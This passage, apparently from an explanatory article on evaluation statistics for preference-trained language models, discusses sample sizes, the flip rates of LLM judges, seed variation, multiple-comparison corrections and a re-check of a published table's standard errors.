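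Most pairs of chat models are much easier to separate. Among Chatbot Arena pairs with at least 200 non-tie votes, Lee found that the median win rate was 32 points from 50%, a gap that takes only 26 judgments to detect. But 17.6% of the pairs were within 10 points of an even split. Lee also suggests that pairs with a clear winner attract more votes, so they may be overrepresented.

Lee recommends estimating the difference from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, then using the formula to plan the full study. In his example, one model wins 56% of a pilot of 50, which gives the 731 in the table. However, the standard error of that pilot is 7 points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 42% to 70%. It makes more sense to start from the smallest difference that would matter in practice and calculate how many judgments are needed to detect it.

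The formula also assumes independent judgments. Seven hundred people rating the same 50 prompts would provide less information about new prompts than 700 people rating 700 prompts. Lee proves that when a difference is spread thinly over all kinds of prompts, no way of distributing the judgments does much better than sampling each kind in proportion to how common it is. If the difference is concentrated in a few kinds, a small first round can identify them and a second round can focus on them.

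A study that lacks the power to detect a small difference can't establish that two methods are equally good. A confidence interval is more informative than the words "not significant". An interval from −0.5 to 0.8 points rules out a large difference, whereas one from −3 to 5 does not.

### Ten runs of the same judge

Researchers often set the judge's temperature to zero, hoping to get the same verdict every time. Ayyagari tested this with four judges, which compared answers from ten models with the baseline answers of AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. Each judge was run ten times on the same answers at temperature zero. The flip rate is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison, including a win in one run and a tie in the other.

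Ayyagari also tested which models the benchmark can reliably separate by ranking the ten models and running a paired bootstrap on each of the nine neighbouring pairs. Each of the 20,000 rounds resampled the prompts and randomly picked one of the ten verdicts for each prompt. A pair counted as inseparable if the higher-ranked model stayed ahead in fewer than 95% of the rounds.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Inseparable neighbours, Arena-Hard | Inseparable neighbours, AlpacaEval 2 |
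|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.9% | 5.3% | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 7 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | – | 7 of 9 | – |

Most comparisons never flipped. For Gemini, the study's main judge, 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons flipped at least once in ten runs, and two runs disagreed on those comparisons about 40% of the time. Some of the differences between judges may come from caching, where the provider returns a stored reply instead of running the model again. Ayyagari didn't switch caching off, so the true flip rates could be higher, including for Haiku, which was very consistent.

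The flips largely cancelled out in the overall scores. Gemini put the same models in its top three and top five in all ten runs. Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in 51–62% of pairs of runs. For each judge, the top model stayed the same across runs, and so did the set of models that beat the baseline overall.

Most of the uncertainty in the ranks came from the choice of prompts. Haiku hardly ever flipped a verdict, yet it left as many pairs of neighbouring models inseparable on Arena-Hard as any other judge. Ayyagari repeated the bootstrap after averaging each model's ten verdicts on each prompt, which removes nearly all the judge's randomness. The number of inseparable pairs fell by one in one of the seven combinations of judge and benchmark and stayed the same in the other six.

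Counting inseparable pairs is a crude way to measure the effect of judge noise, because the noise can't add a pair that the choice of prompts has already made inseparable. When Ayyagari kept the prompts fixed and varied only the verdicts, three or four of the nine Arena-Hard pairs were still inseparable.

The flip rate also gives a rough idea of how much repeated judging would help. If 5.3% of plain win-or-loss verdicts flip, the judge's randomness contributes half of that, about 0.026, to the variance of each verdict, which totals 0.1875 at a 25% win rate. Removing all of that randomness would therefore lower the standard error only from 1.53 to 1.41 points.

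Repeating the judge's verdicts helps more in a paired comparison, because pairing cancels much of the variation between prompts but none of the judge's randomness. In the example with methods A and B, many repeated verdicts would lower the paired error from 1.42 to about 1.17 points. Ayyagari recommends running the judge at least five times. That seems reasonable when two methods perform similarly, but more prompts would help with every comparison.

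The counts don't apply directly to preference methods because the ten models weren't variants of one training run. Models trained from the same starting model with two different losses may be closer in quality, which makes them harder to separate, but the verdicts on them may also be more strongly correlated, which makes pairing more effective. The study also held the answers fixed, so it doesn't measure the noise from sampling new ones.

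### Agreement between judges

Averaging many runs of one judge doesn't remove disagreements between judges. Ayyagari measured agreement between pairs of judges with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. On AlpacaEval 2, $\tau$ ranged from 0.87 to 0.96. On Arena-Hard, where the length limit cut off some answers, it ranged from 0.42 for Gemini and Sonnet 4.6 to 0.87 for Gemini and Haiku.

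Ayyagari also listed 15 orderings that one might expect among the ten models, such as a newer version beating an older one. Most came from the developers' own product tiers or from public leaderboards. With Gemini as the judge, 12 of them held in all ten runs, but only 8 held in every run of every judge that tested them. The other seven failed for different reasons:

- The judges disagreed about the winner in three cases.
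- One judge's winner changed between runs in two cases. Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B had AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 39.6% and 39.3%, and Gemini reversed their order in four of the ten runs.
- Every judge preferred the other model in two cases.

This test is demanding because an ordering fails if a single run contradicts it. If each judge's majority verdict decides instead, 10 of the 15 orderings hold. Ayyagari chose the orderings rather than sampling them from published papers, so the failure rate is weak evidence of how many published comparisons are wrong. Every judge saw the same prompts, so the 8 orderings that passed the original test were not tested on new ones.

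### Variation between training seeds

A paired test on two trained models can show that one model is better than the other, but not that the method behind it is better, because another seed might have produced a different winner. The only remedy is to train each method several times with different seeds, since judging more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

The seed effect varies a lot. After fixing the bug that had made his seeds produce identical runs, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each at 1.5B parameters and tested them on GSM8K. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.2 points for IPO, 0.6 for DPO and 1.8 for both KTO and SimPO. At 3B, two DPO runs that differed only in the seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

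Three runs can reveal a problem, but they are too few to measure the variation precisely. For DPO's standard deviation of 0.6 points, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.3 to 3.8 points. The scores are also accuracies on mathematics problems, and their variation may be a poor guide to how much win rates vary.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports win rates for several seeds, but for online DPO. The researchers trained three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters to be harmless, choosing the training pairs either at random or by how informative they seemed. They ran each combination with three seeds. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the standard deviation of the win rate against the fine-tuned starting model ranged from 1 to 5 points.

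With weaker judges, which also labelled the training pairs, results sometimes varied widely between seeds. One Llama model trained on random pairs labelled by a small reward model averaged 73.7%, with a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Oh and colleagues attribute this kind of variation to individual runs that collapsed into incoherent or empty answers. Offline training is probably steadier because the training pairs stay the same from run to run, whereas in online training a small early difference changes the answers the model learns from next.

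Even moderate seed variation can outweigh the uncertainty from the prompts. If each method's win rate varies by $s$ points between seeds and each method has $k$ runs, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\text{SE}_{\text{methods}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}^2 + \frac{2s^2}{k}}$$

With a paired error of 1.4 points, a seed variation of 2 points and one run per method, the total standard error is 3.2 points. Method A's lead is 3.5 points, but it would have to be 6.2 to exceed the noise. With five runs per method, the threshold drops to about 3.7 points. The formula slightly overstates the error because some of the measured variation between seeds comes from answering and judging, which the paired error already includes. But a test based on so few runs should use a somewhat higher threshold than 1.96 standard errors.

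### Correcting for many comparisons

A test at the 5% level wrongly finds a difference in, on average, one of every 20 comparisons between equal methods. If a paper compares seven equally good methods with DPO and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^7$, or 30%. With 19 methods it is 62%. The actual figures are somewhat lower because every comparison uses the same DPO result.

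The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of comparisons. With seven comparisons, each must reach the 0.7% level, and the paired threshold in the example rises from 2.8 to 3.8 points. Method A's 3.5-point lead would pass if the researcher had planned only that comparison, but would fail if A were the best of seven methods.

In Li's 20-loss study, ORPO and DPOP (the DPO-Positive loss) both outperformed DPO, with p-values of 0.013 and 0.019. Either result would have looked like a significant improvement in a paper that tested only that loss, but with 19 comparisons the threshold was 0.0026, and neither met it.

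The correction reduces the power, which was already low with five runs per method. Li states that the design has 80% power to detect differences of 1 point, which he equates with 0.8 standard deviations. A standard calculation gives about 20% power for a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. For 80% power, the difference must be about 2 standard deviations before the correction and more than 3 after it. DPO's scores in that comparison had a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the true improvement would have to be nearly 8 points for the corrected test to have 80% power.

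The Holm correction is a less strict alternative. It tests the smallest p-value at 5% divided by the number of comparisons, the next smallest at 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. It protects equally well against false positives and never detects fewer real differences. It changes nothing in Li's data, because ORPO would still need a p-value below 0.0028.

Each additional benchmark also counts as a comparison if researchers would present a win on it as evidence for their method. They can avoid most of the penalty for multiple comparisons by naming one main comparison and one main score before looking at the results.

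### Checking a published table

Readers can often check a reported standard error with only the win rate and the number of prompts. The February 2026 preprint of *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* has an appendix table of AlpacaEval 2 results for two base models, with 16 standard errors from the benchmark's own software. Every raw win rate corresponds to a whole number of wins out of 805 prompts (16.77% is 135 wins), which suggests that the judge gave plain wins and losses. The binomial formula should therefore reproduce the standard errors.

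It does for 14 of the 16, to every printed digit, if the variance is calculated with a divisor of 804, as is usual for a sample, instead of 805. The two exceptions are both for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Printed standard error | Calculated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.37% | 16.77% | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| SimPO | 6.92% | 13.17% | 1.19 | 1.19 |
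| SelectiveDPO | 8.85% | 30.43% | 1.76 | 1.62 |
| MixDPO | 14.42% | 36.65% | 0.92 | 1.70 |

An error of 0.92 would fit a win rate of about 7%, and 1.76 would fit one close to 50%. The two values may come from other evaluations. The paper's main results also suggest more than one evaluation, because they list slightly different scores for some of the same models, such as 14.04% for SimPO.

The discrepancy doesn't affect the main comparison of raw win rates, because MixDPO leads DPO by 19.9 points, about nine times the standard error of the difference even with the larger value. The printed standard errors apply only to the raw win rates, so the table doesn't show the uncertainty in MixDPO's 5-point lead on the length-controlled rate.

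SelectiveDPO leads DPO by more than six standard errors on the raw win rate, so chance can't explain the gap, but the lead disappears on the length-controlled rate. A significance test can show that the judge preferred SelectiveDPO's answers, but not that they were better rather than just longer.

Standard errors also leave out differences between evaluations. The DPO model in this table had about twice the length-controlled win rate in the SimPO paper, a nine-point gap that is far larger than the random error in either evaluation. The newer evaluation used GPT-4.1 as the judge, which probably explains much of the gap.

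The results for Mistral 7B are much closer. MixDPO won on 54 prompts and DPO on 38, a difference of 2 points. If the two methods never won on the same prompt, a paired test would give a p-value of about 0.12. If they both won on 20 of the same prompts, the p-value would be about 0.04. The table gives only the totals, so a reader would need the individual verdicts to know whether the difference is significant at the 5% level.
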